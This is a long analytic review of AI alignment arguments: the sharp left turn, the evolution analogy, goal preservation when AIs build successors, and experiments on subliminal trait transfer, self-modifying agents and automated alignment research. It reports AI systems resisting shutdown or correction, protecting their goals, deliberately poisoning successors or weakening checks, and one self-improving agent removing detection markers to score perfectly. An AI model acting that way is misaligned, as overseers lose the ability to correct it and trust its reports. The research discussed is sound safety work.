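The models in the previous section derive consequences from an assumed flawed objective or growth rate. In human history, a rapid gain in capability and a divergence of goals actually occurred together. Natural selection is the only process we know of that has produced general intelligence, and people use that intelligence mostly for things other than spreading their genes. Researchers disagree about whether AI training resembles natural selection closely enough for the comparison to be useful.

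### From hunger to contraception

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. Biologists measure an individual's success by its inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the gene copies it passes on through its own offspring and through the relatives it helps. A childless aunt who helps raise her sister's children can do fairly well by this measure.

Our ancestors could not want fitness itself, because they had no concept of a gene. They had hunger, a taste for sweet food, sexual desire and an aversion to pain. In the environment where these wants evolved, people who acted on them usually left more surviving children, so the wants were good proxies for fitness.

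People later became able to reason about almost anything, including genes. They can now work out which actions would spread their genes most, but few want to take them. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, points out that people who explicitly wanted fitness would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. Instead, people invented contraception, which lets them satisfy sexual desire without having children. Natural selection has not had time to respond, because the contraceptive pill has existed for fewer than three human generations and changing a common desire usually takes many more.

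The divergence also came late. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) says the human rise in capability took about 50,000 years. Farming began about 40,000 years in, and even that did not immediately break the link between what people wanted and what spread their genes. Contraception and much other technology then arrived in one fast burst. On this account, an observer who watched only the first 40,000 years would have seen capability grow with little sign of divergence.

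Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, in Byrnes's summary, doubt that people have diverged very far, since humans have not gone extinct and most people still want children. Population size can't settle the matter, because fitness is relative. If everyone has twice as many children, nobody's genes gain on anyone else's. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares makes the modest claim that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value, as when a couple who could afford six children stop at two. His more controversial claim is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

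### Why capabilities might generalise further than alignment

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, uses this history to explain the sharp left turn. He expects that some developer's AI will eventually generalise well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It probably won't need training in its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon without having been bred for rocket engineering. Soares predicts that its good behaviour will not generalise along with its abilities. He considers recursive self-improvement only one possible route to such a jump in ability, since people outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

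He imagines a company that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. It teaches them to let certain characters remove them from a game, to avoid stripping a landscape of its resources, and to answer moral questions correctly. It also trains them not to convince themselves that bad situations are unlikely. After the sharp left turn, the training against wishful thinking still works, because accurate beliefs help a system achieve any goal. The training to accept shutdown fails, because being shut down gets in the way of most goals.

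Soares argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He compares capabilities to an "attractor well" that systems tend to slide into, whatever they are optimising for, and sees no similar well pulling their objectives towards human preferences. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to feedback. When a system has a false belief, "reality hits back" at its wrong predictions, and training corrects it. A goal that fits the training target in every tested case but departs from it elsewhere produces no such error for training to correct.

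*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), a post written at the AI company Goodfire, illustrates this with two flaws that training might leave in a model. The first is a false rule that problems involving logarithms almost always have answers starting with the digit 2. When the model later designs a bridge, its simulation gives nonsense, so it looks for the error and stops trusting the rule. The second flaw is a desire to be nice mixed with a desire to make people dependent on it. The model may notice both desires, but it can't use a failed calculation to work out which one to drop, and it might even drop the desire to be nice.

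People also tend to correct their inherited flaws only when those flaws stop them from getting what they want. A rush of adrenaline helps someone escape a tiger but can ruin a maths exam, so students learn to calm themselves. Sexual desire without reproduction also departs from what natural selection favoured, but people don't try to correct it because it doesn't get in their way.

The lack of correction does not by itself make a goal worse. By the same argument, a system that started with the right goal would probably keep it. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason to expect a flaw at the start, or something that introduces one later. The Goodfire post suggests that flaws are likely at the start because training rewards are imperfect. For example, human raters may prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, so a sincere model would score lower than a flattering one.

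A review of Soares's essay, *Sharp Left Turn*, describes how a flaw might appear later in training. Early on, a network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together serve some goal. Training then favours whatever performs better, which may be a more unified agent. That agent could have a different goal, and nothing in the process would preserve the original one. The reviewer admits to not having worked on the problem, and the account is a conjecture with no measurements to support it.

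Soares thinks greater capability would also work directly against some of the constraints that developers add. Yudkowsky compares teaching a capable system to accept shutdown with teaching a good mathematician that 222 + 222 = 555. The lesson might hold for familiar problems, but it conflicts with everything else the mathematician knows. The comparison fits only if wanting to stay on follows from competence, and the results of Gallow and of Turner and colleagues don't settle whether it does in trained systems.

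Soares's prediction is hard to test before it matters. He says models that answer moral questions well would not reassure him, since he expects systems to improve on such measures before the sharp left turn. He concedes that sceptics are therefore liable to stay sceptical until it is too late, and calls this inconvenient. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify those thresholds.

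### Which claims need a sudden jump

*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) breaks the scenario into separate claims, some of them optional. Few of the claims require AI to improve suddenly.

| Claim | Does it need a sudden jump? |
|---|---|
| Capabilities generalise to many domains without specific training in each. | No |
| Capabilities in different domains generalise at the same time (optional). | No. They could all rise together over several years. |
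| Capabilities generalise in a single jump (optional). | Yes |
| Alignment techniques that used to work stop working. | No, but a jump would leave developers no intermediate systems on which to discover the failure. |
| People do not notice the change in time to act. | Usually, though people who weren't paying attention could also miss a slow change. |
| People notice but cannot fix alignment in time. | No. A slow change could still outpace research on a very hard problem. |

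One researcher later described the sharp left turn as a special case of a broader threat, in which capabilities generalise far and people fail to intervene. The broader threat doesn't require a jump or simultaneous progress in every domain. Smooth improvement in AI would therefore rule out the most dramatic version of Soares's scenario, but not the broader threat.

Smooth progress in each skill can also produce a jump in what a system can do. Suppose an AI gets steadily better at planning, programming and negotiation but forgets everything after an hour. None of these skills is much use for a year-long project. If its developers then give it a reliable memory, all three skills become useful for long projects at the same time. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a system's understanding of its own situation might have a similar effect, because the system could use it to direct abilities it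 already had.

They also describe ways a system might learn faster than its training can change it. For instance, it could write documents for itself and build on them later. People did something comparable when they began to learn from one another much faster than their genes could change.

### What culture changed

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that the jump in human capabilities had a specific cause that does not apply to AI. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. The next generation inherits slightly different genes and starts learning again. Human brains had been improving gradually, but the results of learning began to build up across generations only when humans developed a culture that could pass on part of what each generation had learned.

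Pope roughly estimates how much this mattered. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn survives them, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. The estimate does not account for how much information each update carries, but even if it were a thousand times too high, culture would still advance a hundred times faster.

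AI developers put most of their computing power into a few large training runs and keep the results. To copy evolution, they would have to run billions of steps of learning, throw away the result and make one small adjustment before starting again. Pope says that nobody would do this, even if they cared only about capability, because it is so inefficient.

Developers also discard earlier training when they train many new models from scratch, but Pope argues that recovering it would bring a much smaller gain. If each new model uses ten times as much computing power as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse would add little.

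Pope also disputes that human history shows goals failing to generalise, because modern people did not grow up on the savannah and then move to cities. Each person learns afresh, with brain circuits much like their ancestors' but from different experiences. Pope therefore regards ancient and modern humans as different training runs and finds their different behaviour unsurprising.

Kaj Sotala makes a related objection in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). Evolution keeps changing the traits it selects for, whereas someone training an AI to classify pictures applies the same test throughout. He argues that if the analogy holds at all, AI systems should be more likely than animals to do what their training selected for. One reader accepted most of his facts about evolution but still considered natural selection a reasonable analogy for AI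 systems that learn the wrong goal. A constant test helps only in the situations it covers, and an AI with a misgeneralised goal can pass it every time.

Pope still thinks fast growth is possible, because AI systems could contribute to AI research or seek out new training data that improved their own abilities. He expects neither to produce a jump as large as the one that culture brought, and he thinks developers could study both in existing systems first. He also expects alignment techniques to survive such advances. To support this, he lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent improvements in capability, such as better ways to choose the size of a model, and predicts no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs. He proposes testing randomly chosen pairs.

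Pope's list is better evidence about small advances than about large ones. Most of the eleven improvements make training cheaper, more stable or more efficient without changing its purpose. Pope is more worried about AI systems that refine their own training data, because models get their values much more from data than from design details. He still considers the risk manageable.

### Judging and achieving

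In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge reverses Soares's claim. He argues that it is easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about, so a system's grasp of human values should extend further than its ability to act on them. Byrnes gives the example of a person who doesn't know how to create a plague but is firmly against creating one.

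Part of Millidge's evidence comes from how developers train language models. They often use a reward model, which scores another model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The part that produces the score can be as simple as a single layer on top of a general language model, and developers have never needed to put much effort into training it. Human writing is also full of discussion about what people value, so a model learns a lot about human values while learning to predict text.

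He also points out that checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one, and that young children know what they want, and when they aren't getting it, long before they are any good at getting it. A cautious system could also handle doubts about values more easily than doubts about facts, because it can treat any outcome whose value it is unsure about as bad, whereas it has to act correctly despite uncertainty about how the world works to achieve anything difficult.

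Much of Millidge's argument is compatible with Soares's, because they address different questions. Millidge mostly shows that a system can learn what people value. Soares expects capable systems to understand this but doubts that they will pursue it. The adrenaline and contraception examples show the difference, since people who understand genetic fitness still don't aim at it. Millidge acknowledges that he does not fully understand how to instil values in a system that learns partly by habit and partly by planning.

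A system's proposed plan is also harder to judge than an outcome it describes. Most people can say whether they want a cure for cancer, but far fewer can tell whether a 10,000-page plan for producing one would also release something dangerous. Yudkowsky argues that people could not foresee all the consequences of a plan by a system much more capable than themselves. Millidge raises a similar problem with reward models. If a stronger system optimises directly against one without restraint, it may find answers that the reward model wrongly scores as good.

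OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests whether one attempt to instil values carries over to new situations. Researchers gave models extra training on documents meant to make them either more or less aligned. The two kinds of document led to different behaviour in tests that resembled the training material, but the difference shrank as the tests became less similar to it. In more realistic chat and agent tasks, both groups of models got similar scores. This counts against assuming that good values will spread from any kind of training, but the bad values didn't spread either. OpenAI describes the results as early and still hopes that other versions of the method will generalise better.

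### How much a system learns on its own

Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designs that resemble the brain, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. But he thinks Pope's account leaves out much of what made culture powerful. To make progress, people have to select the ideas that work and keep building on them, as well as pass them on. Mathematicians who spend a month in a locked building with pens and paper can come out with new and better mathematics, even without any new data.

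He replaces natural selection with an imaginary designer called Ev, who builds the first humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to have high genetic fitness, so she gives them a general ability to learn and a set of innate drives, such as hunger and an aversion to pain. She tests them in Africa, sees that they behave as she hoped, and leaves. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games, birth control and drugs that suppress appetite. Her design hasn't changed, but people have created options she never tested.

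This version avoids much of Pope's objection, because Ev does not discard billions of steps of learning each time she makes a small change to her design. She resembles a programmer who chooses an AI's rewards and then lets it learn. This version also makes Pope's point about separate training runs less reassuring, since the same innate drives led to unexpected behaviour once people had changed their surroundings.

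Ev would still recognize some human behaviour. A comment on Byrnes's essay notes that people still avoid pain and injury, though the dangers now include cars as well as predators. The commenter expects "don't kill humans" to be a similarly high priority in the training of almost all AI systems. Another commenter notes that developers give AI far more detailed guidance than Ev gave people, including millions of stories, legal judgements and explicit rules of conduct. Byrnes replies that these arguments concern systems that do not yet do open-ended learning without supervision, so evidence from current models cannot settle the question.

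Byrnes uses this difference to reconcile Soares with Pope and Millidge. If people give feedback on each new idea as a system develops it, alignment may generalise further than capabilities. If the system works alone for a long time, it can invent options and ways of thinking that its training never covered. Its abilities will still work, because experiments and failed plans continue to correct them, but its motives may no longer lead to the behaviour that people liked. Byrnes leans towards pessimism because he expects people to eventually build systems that work alone like this.

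In early 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models did not combine generating, selecting and building on ideas to any significant degree. A model could detect its own mistake within a conversation, but this did not permanently change the model. Current systems are further along his scale in some respects.

| Setting | What selects the ideas | Where the gains build up |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot answers questions | Mostly the user | In the conversation, until it ends |
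| A system practises long tasks with checkable answers | Automatic tests | In the system itself, until training stops |
| AI systems help to build a successor | Experiments, automatic tests and human supervisors | In the successor |
| Human science | Experiments and researchers' judgement | In books, tools and teaching |

Long reinforcement learning, in which a system earns rewards by trial and error on extended tasks, contains all three of Byrnes's ingredients. The system tries many approaches, tests pick out the ones that succeed, and training builds them into the system. But this works best in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Byrnes is more concerned about systems that could judge ideas for themselves in any field, including those without such a check, such as law, business and philosophy.

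Reinforcement learning of this kind is also a practical example of the asymmetry Yudkowsky describes. Training a system on whether its programs run will correct bad programs but will not directly correct bad reasons for writing them. The Goodfire post argues that long, open-ended tasks make the problem worse, because engineers find it harder to predict which motives will score best. A system with something like human empathy might spend time wondering whether another ten million calculus problems are worth doing, and score lower than a less humanlike system that just does them.

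AI systems that help build their successors are harder to fit into this comparison. Byrnes treats AI research by AI as a separate kind of progress. He compares it to early humans breeding more intelligent descendants, whereas people actually went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains. On this definition, Claude's growing share of the research at Anthropic does not show that it can learn in an open-ended way on its own.

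Even so, a laboratory and its AI systems together can pass knowledge from one generation to the next, much as human culture does. People still supervise this process, so it is nearer the end of Byrnes's scale where he thinks alignment is more likely to keep up. It would move towards the other end if supervisors began approving research they could no longer follow.

### What one case can support

The argument's defenders and opponents disagree partly about how to use one example, human evolution. Yudkowsky calls it "our one data point" for an optimisation process producing general intelligence, and he distrusts anyone who sets it aside in favour of cases where no general intelligence emerged. Pope replies that if we know what caused something to happen to humans, and that cause is absent from AI development, the example should not affect our forecasts at all.

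Pope has the better case on speed. Much of the jump in human capabilities is explained by the huge gap between learning in a lifetime and learning through genes. AI training has no gap of that size, so forecasts of an intelligence explosion need to rest on evidence about AI research, such as estimates of the returns to that research. Pope's case on goals is less complete, because in Byrnes's story there is still reason to worry about unexpected motives even without such a gap.

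*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* sets out the usual argument, which concludes from the human case that alignment "doesn't happen by default". The case shows that strong selection for a target can produce intelligent beings who do not pursue it, but not how often this happens. Suppose someone initially considers every frequency from 0% to 100% equally likely. After seeing one case of divergence, their best estimate rises from 50% to 67%, but the 95% credible interval still runs from 16% to 99%. Even this weak inference assumes that AI training and natural selection are the same kind of process, which Pope denies.

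The human case also only partly supports the idea that rapid capability gain causes goals to diverge. People enjoyed sex and sweet food for their own sake long before they had contraceptives or ice cream. Greater capability gave them new ways to satisfy these wants, which exposed an existing difference between the wants and fitness. If AI follows the same pattern, developers would have the best chance of finding a flawed goal before the system becomes much more capable, but they would have to test the system in situations it cannot yet create for itself.

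Natural selection has no foresight, cannot inspect a brain for unwanted motives, and takes many generations to correct a mistake. Developers can anticipate problems and retrain a system within months, but their systems may also change much faster than people ever did. Human history provides no basis for estimating whether developers could correct problems quickly enough to keep up with those changes.

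## Whether goals carry over when an AI builds its successor

An AI system that helps build its successor can influence what the successor wants, whereas human parents pass on hunger and sexual desire without choosing to. The system might therefore try to pass on its own goals, though it might fail. If goals carry over reliably, developers need to get them right only once, but an early mistake could persist through every later generation. If goals change between generations, good goals in the first system give little assurance about the goals of later ones.

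### Why an agent might protect its goals

Omohundro and Bostrom both expect capable agents to protect their goals when they modify themselves. Bostrom's reason, as *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises it, is that an agent is more likely to act on its present goals in the future if it still has them. Suppose a system has the goal of ending malaria and could change that goal to composing music. After the change it would do nothing about malaria, so it has a reason to keep its present goal and to give the same goal to any successor it builds.

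The same reasoning applies to goals that people consider flawed. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AI systems able to improve themselves will do so, but not necessarily in ways people would like.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points to exceptions in situations where other agents respond to an agent's goals. For example, lenders might refuse to lend to a trading system whose only goal is profit. The system could then earn more by rewriting itself to value honesty and letting lenders inspect the result.

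Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a more basic objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, arguing that means-end rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all. An agent is irrational in this sense if it has a goal and fails to take the means that the goal requires. Suppose that on Monday the system wants to end malaria, and on Tuesday it no longer does. Neglecting malaria on Tuesday is not means-end irrational, because the system never has the goal while failing to pursue it.

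The objection is strongest when a goal lapses and weaker when an agent deliberately rewrites it. An agent that rewrites its goal of ending malaria still has that goal when it acts, and the act makes an end to malaria less likely. One reader's reply to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* describes an agent that adds up the value of all future states, judging each by its current values. Such an agent would resist any change to those values. The reader thinks developers will probably build agents like this, because people are roughly like this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that are not.

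Another reader suspects that the dispute is only about the word "goal". Gandhi cared about avoiding murder and would presumably have refused a pill that made him enjoy murder, whatever philosophers decided about means-end rationality. If AI systems care about outcomes in the same way, they will protect what they care about.

Even so, the objection allows for systems that do not protect their goals. An employee can work hard on a project and feel no loss when a manager assigns her to another. A system might likewise pursue a task while it has it, with no preference about what its goals will be next week. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together. The same is true of preserving a goal. If a system wants to end malaria and also wants its developers to be able to correct it, resisting correction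 might set back the second goal more than it advances the first. Whether real systems protect their goals therefore depends on what training has made them care about, which we cannot deduce from the definition of rationality.

### The difficulty of proving that a successor is safe

An agent that wants to pass on its goals also needs a way to know that its successor will pursue them. *Tiling Agents*, a reference article, describes agents that build similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an idealised agent of this kind, which accepts a successor only if it can prove that the successor is safe. They found that even this agent runs into a problem, which they named the Löbian obstacle.

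Suppose the agent reasons in a fixed system of logic, T, and takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. Its successor will follow the same rule but will think faster and find longer proofs. The agent cannot check each of the successor's future actions in advance, because that would mean doing all of the successor's thinking itself. It needs a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
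2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent cannot prove the second step. If T could prove that whatever it proves is true, it could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". T can already prove that 0 is not 1, so it could then prove that it will never prove 0 = 1. This amounts to proving that T is consistent, which Kurt Gödel showed no consistent system of this kind can do.

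Martin Löb's theorem extends the result from 0 = 1 to every statement. T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only for statements S that T can prove anyway. The agent can therefore trust its successor's conclusions only where it could have proved them itself, which defeats much of the purpose of building a more capable successor.

An agent can get around this by using a stronger logic than its successor, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But then each generation would have to use a weaker logic than the last, even as its computing power grew. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical methods that avoid this decline, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved, especially for agents that reason with probabilities.

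Researchers disagree about how much the obstacle matters. A reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for work on tiling, agrees that the obstacle is relevant to systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence, but would prefer research that assumes part of the learning algorithm stays fixed. Such a system could become very powerful without ever having to approve a new way of reasoning, and people might find it easier to show that it has desirable properties.

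Today's systems do not require proof. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, trace the shift away from it, starting with Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Later practical systems make a change, run some tests and keep it if the score improves. The Löbian obstacle will not stop such systems from building successors. But confidence in a successor can be no better than the tests, and a test of programming ability provides very little evidence about goals.

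### Whether an AI would decline to improve itself

An AI might prefer not to build a successor whose goals it cannot be sure of. Chalmers mentioned this as a possible brake on an intelligence explosion, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, develops the idea in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable system with different goals also apply to a less capable AI.

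An AI could end up competing with its successor even if it gave the successor its own training objective, an option people lack because they cannot write down everything they value. Salib imagines a system, AI1, that developers have rewarded for making paperclips. If the objective credits each system only for the paperclips it makes itself, a successor with the same objective, AI2, becomes AI1's rival for metal.

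Sharing a single objective doesn't solve the problem either, because AI1 may have learned to value bending metal into shape instead of the objective itself. AI2 might discover that casting paperclips is faster and learn to value casting. AI2 would then make more paperclips than AI1 did, but AI1 would still regard AI2 as a failure. AI1 cannot copy its own goal directly into AI2, because that goal is scattered across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

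Whether an AI acts on this worry depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk, and to align a successor. It will pause if it recognises the risk before it can align a successor, but has no need to if it learns to align successors first. Salib thinks that recognising the risk will come first, because most people can follow the argument, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while near human ability, at least "if AIs have their way". He adds that an early solution to alignment would be good news, since it would mean the problem was easier than people had feared.

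The weakest part of the prediction may be the condition that AIs get their way, because developers currently decide what to build. A comment on *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively* argues that once AI systems can improve themselves, their makers will have them do it. The share of AI research that Claude leads at Anthropic has grown rapidly, which fits this comment better than it fits a plateau. This growth doesn't refute Salib, since Claude may lack the lasting goals his argument requires.

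Competition could also push AI systems to make improvements they would rather avoid, as it does with companies. Salib replies that AI systems may cooperate more easily than people do, citing work in algorithmic game theory. For instance, two programs that can read each other's code can make promises that each can verify. But he also argues that alignment is hard for an AI because it cannot read goals in a network's parameters. If so, it will have the same difficulty verifying a rival's promise.

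Another reply is that many improvements don't change an AI's goals, such as getting faster chips, making copies of itself or speeding up the software it uses. Salib answers that copies compete if each one's goals refer to itself, and that large groups often behave in ways none of their members intended. In line with this, Anthropic has since reported that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Salib considers faster hardware fairly safe for the AI, although he thinks a much faster system might develop different priorities. His answers show that these improvements carry some risk, but not that the risk would outweigh the benefit. Speeding up outside software seems to carry almost no risk.

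In a discussion of the argument, Salib considered whether an AI could improve gradually and go back if its goals began to change. He replied that the changed system would want to keep its new goals, so the AI would have to detect the change just before it happened. He doubted that it could do this unless it had learned to interpret its own parameters.

An AI might also build a successor carelessly, just as many people understand the argument for AI risk and build more capable systems anyway. But accepting the risk isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 10 units of whatever it values if it stays as it is, 100 if it builds a successor that shares its goals, and nothing if the successor does not. Building the successor has the higher expected value if the chance that it will share the AI's goals is above 10%. If the AI expects its developers to replace it next month, staying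 as it is may achieve almost nothing, and even a very small chance would be worth taking.

Salib's argument therefore applies best to an AI that has lasting goals, is free to choose, and expects to remain in place if it waits. An AI in a weaker position has more reason to act quickly and influence its successor while it can.

### Small failures over many generations

Suppose developers start with a well-aligned system, and each time a system builds its successor there is a 99% chance that the intended goals survive. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, a hundredfold gain takes about 50 generations, and the chance that the goals survive all of them is 0.99^50, or about 60%. If people check each successor and repair nine in ten failures, the chance of an uncorrected failure falls to 0.1% per generation, and the chance that the goals survive all 50 generations rises to about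 95%.

These figures are based on a constant failure rate. The actual rate could fall if each system is better at alignment research than the last, or rise if more capable systems are harder to align.

| Chance of an uncorrected failure | Goals survive 20 generations | Goals survive 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 82% | 60% |
| 0.1% every time | 98% | 95% |
| 1% at first, then halves each generation | 98% | 98% |
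| 1% at first, then grows by a tenth each generation | 56% | Almost never |

In the long run, the trend in the rate matters more than where it starts. If the rate keeps halving each generation, nearly all the danger lies in the first few generations.

The calculation also treats each failure as complete, but goals might change a little at a time. If each of 50 generations moves them one small step in the same direction, they end up 50 steps away. If the steps are in random directions, they partly cancel, and the typical distance is only about seven steps. A steady bias in training, such as a preference for agreeable answers, would therefore do more damage than random errors of the same size.

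The most important assumption is that failures are independent, so one failure doesn't make the next more likely. This is reasonable for accidents. Suppose each handover has a 1% chance of introducing an accidental flaw, and each check has a 90% chance of finding any flaw present, old or new. If a flaw escapes one check, the next will probably catch it. In the long run, only about one generation in 900 would have an undetected flaw.

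A system that tries to pass a divergent goal on to its successors could break this pattern. If it knows how it passed the check, it can build a successor that passes the same way. Any flaw that passes once then passes in every later generation, and the chance of having one by the fiftieth generation is about 5%, roughly 45 times as high as in the accidental case. The chance could be higher still if the system also weakened the checks. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors, and Ord warns that a single unaligned system might deliberately corrupt all the systems that follow it.

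Independence can also fail in a helpful way, because a well-aligned system that understands the danger could look for flaws in its successor that people would have missed. Both possibilities make the early generations especially important, because those systems will influence whether later ones get better or worse.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Nobody has measured the failure rate over 50 generations, but researchers have studied single handovers. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues tested whether one language model can pass a trait to another through unrelated data. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded responses that contained anything except numbers and used 10,000 of the rest to train a student, a fresh copy of the original model. When asked for its favourite animal, the student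 chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training.

Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues used teachers that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. They filtered the teachers' outputs, removing numbers with sinister associations such as 666. Students trained on the filtered numbers, or on filtered solutions to maths problems, sometimes gave malicious answers to ordinary questions.

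The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models (the networks that developers train first and then adapt). This suggests that the numbers did not contain information about owls that any model could learn. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If a student starts with the same parameters as its teacher did, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs also tends to move the student towards the teacher in other respects, whatever those outputs are about. In a demonstration with small networks, a student learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits after training only on a teacher's responses to random noise.

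The risk of passing on unwanted traits depends on how a company builds its next model. If it trains the same base model on data generated by the previous version, unwanted traits could carry over even if people read all the data and find nothing wrong. If it trains a new base model from scratch, hidden traits are much less likely to carry over, although the new model can still learn any trait that is visible in the text. A company could also reduce the risk by having an unrelated model generate the data.

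The same mechanism might carry good traits from one model to the next, in which case goals would carry over more reliably than anyone could tell from the data. But the owl experiment involved a simple preference, and the teacher wasn't trying to pass it on. It is still unclear how well a complicated goal would carry over, or whether a model could use this mechanism on purpose.

### Agents that change themselves

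Some AI agents change after release by storing memories, writing new tools or training on their own work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shuai Shao and colleagues examined whether such changes make agents less safe. They looked at changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

In one experiment, a coding agent refused 99.4% of a set of harmful programming requests at first, but only 54.4% after it had built up a memory of its past work. In another, a system revised its own workflow to score better on programming problems, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 46% to 6%. Nobody had asked either system to become less careful. Shao and colleagues also describe a customer service agent that learns from its records that refunds bring high ratings and begins to offer them to customers who haven't asked.

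These changes look more like the result of a misspecified objective than of a plan to acquire new goals. The agents improved at what their scores measured, which did not include safety. The agent may have refused less often only because the many examples of completed tasks in front of it weakened a habit. Developers can undo a change in an agent's memory by deleting the memory, but a change to the model's parameters is harder to find and reverse.

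*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), by Siwei Han and colleagues, tested two fairly small language models over repeated rounds in situations where breaking a rule earned more reward than keeping it. The models learned from experience, and those that began by mostly following the rules moved towards breaking them. In groups, successful violations spread from one agent to others. The experiment shows that initial alignment can wear away when later experience rewards something different. It doesn't show how often this would happen elsewhere, because the researchers designed the situations to reward violations.

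A third example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It produces many versions of a coding agent, tests them on programming problems and builds on the more successful ones. It raised its own score on one benchmark from 20% to 50%. The researchers also asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool, such as one that runs tests. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims. The researchers could see this because they had kept a record of every change.

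All of these systems remain far from an intelligence explosion. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang review many attempts at self-improvement and find that most stall quickly. Models that revise their own answers often stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they can make their reasoning worse. The more successful systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, still rely on tests that people designed. These tests give people some control over what the systems become, but any gap in them affects every version.

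The same review discusses a different kind of loss called model collapse, in which the range of what models produce narrows as each generation trains on text from the one before. This is a failure of capability, so it could slow an intelligence explosion. It might also affect alignment if responses to rare but dangerous situations are among the first things to disappear, though the review doesn't test this.

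### AI systems that do alignment research

The failure rate would fall over time if AI systems became good at aligning their successors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether AI models could speed up alignment research as they already speed up work on capabilities. Its AI agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it.

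Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a broader set of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and inventing facts. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the research literature, propose a training method, write its code, and train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model, and the agents shared their results. The score combined three to five tests, and if the model failed to improve on even one of them, the score was zero.

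The agents found methods that reduced all ten behaviours without a large loss of general ability. The leading methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The gains also mostly held in longer conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. When the agents worked with only one test, their improvements did not carry over to others.

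Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to suggest methods, and gave each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the people worked on. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the people closed 20%.

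That comparison favours the agents, who could try a method, see the result and improve it, while the people had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore see the comparison as evidence that agents can search through far more methods than people can once people have decided what to measure, rather than as a direct contest.

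One experiment came closer to an AI aligning its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had produced about 2,400 training examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The result is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the model's results on the same kind of audit that produced the score. The audit covered only ten behaviours, and the difference in capability between the two models was small.

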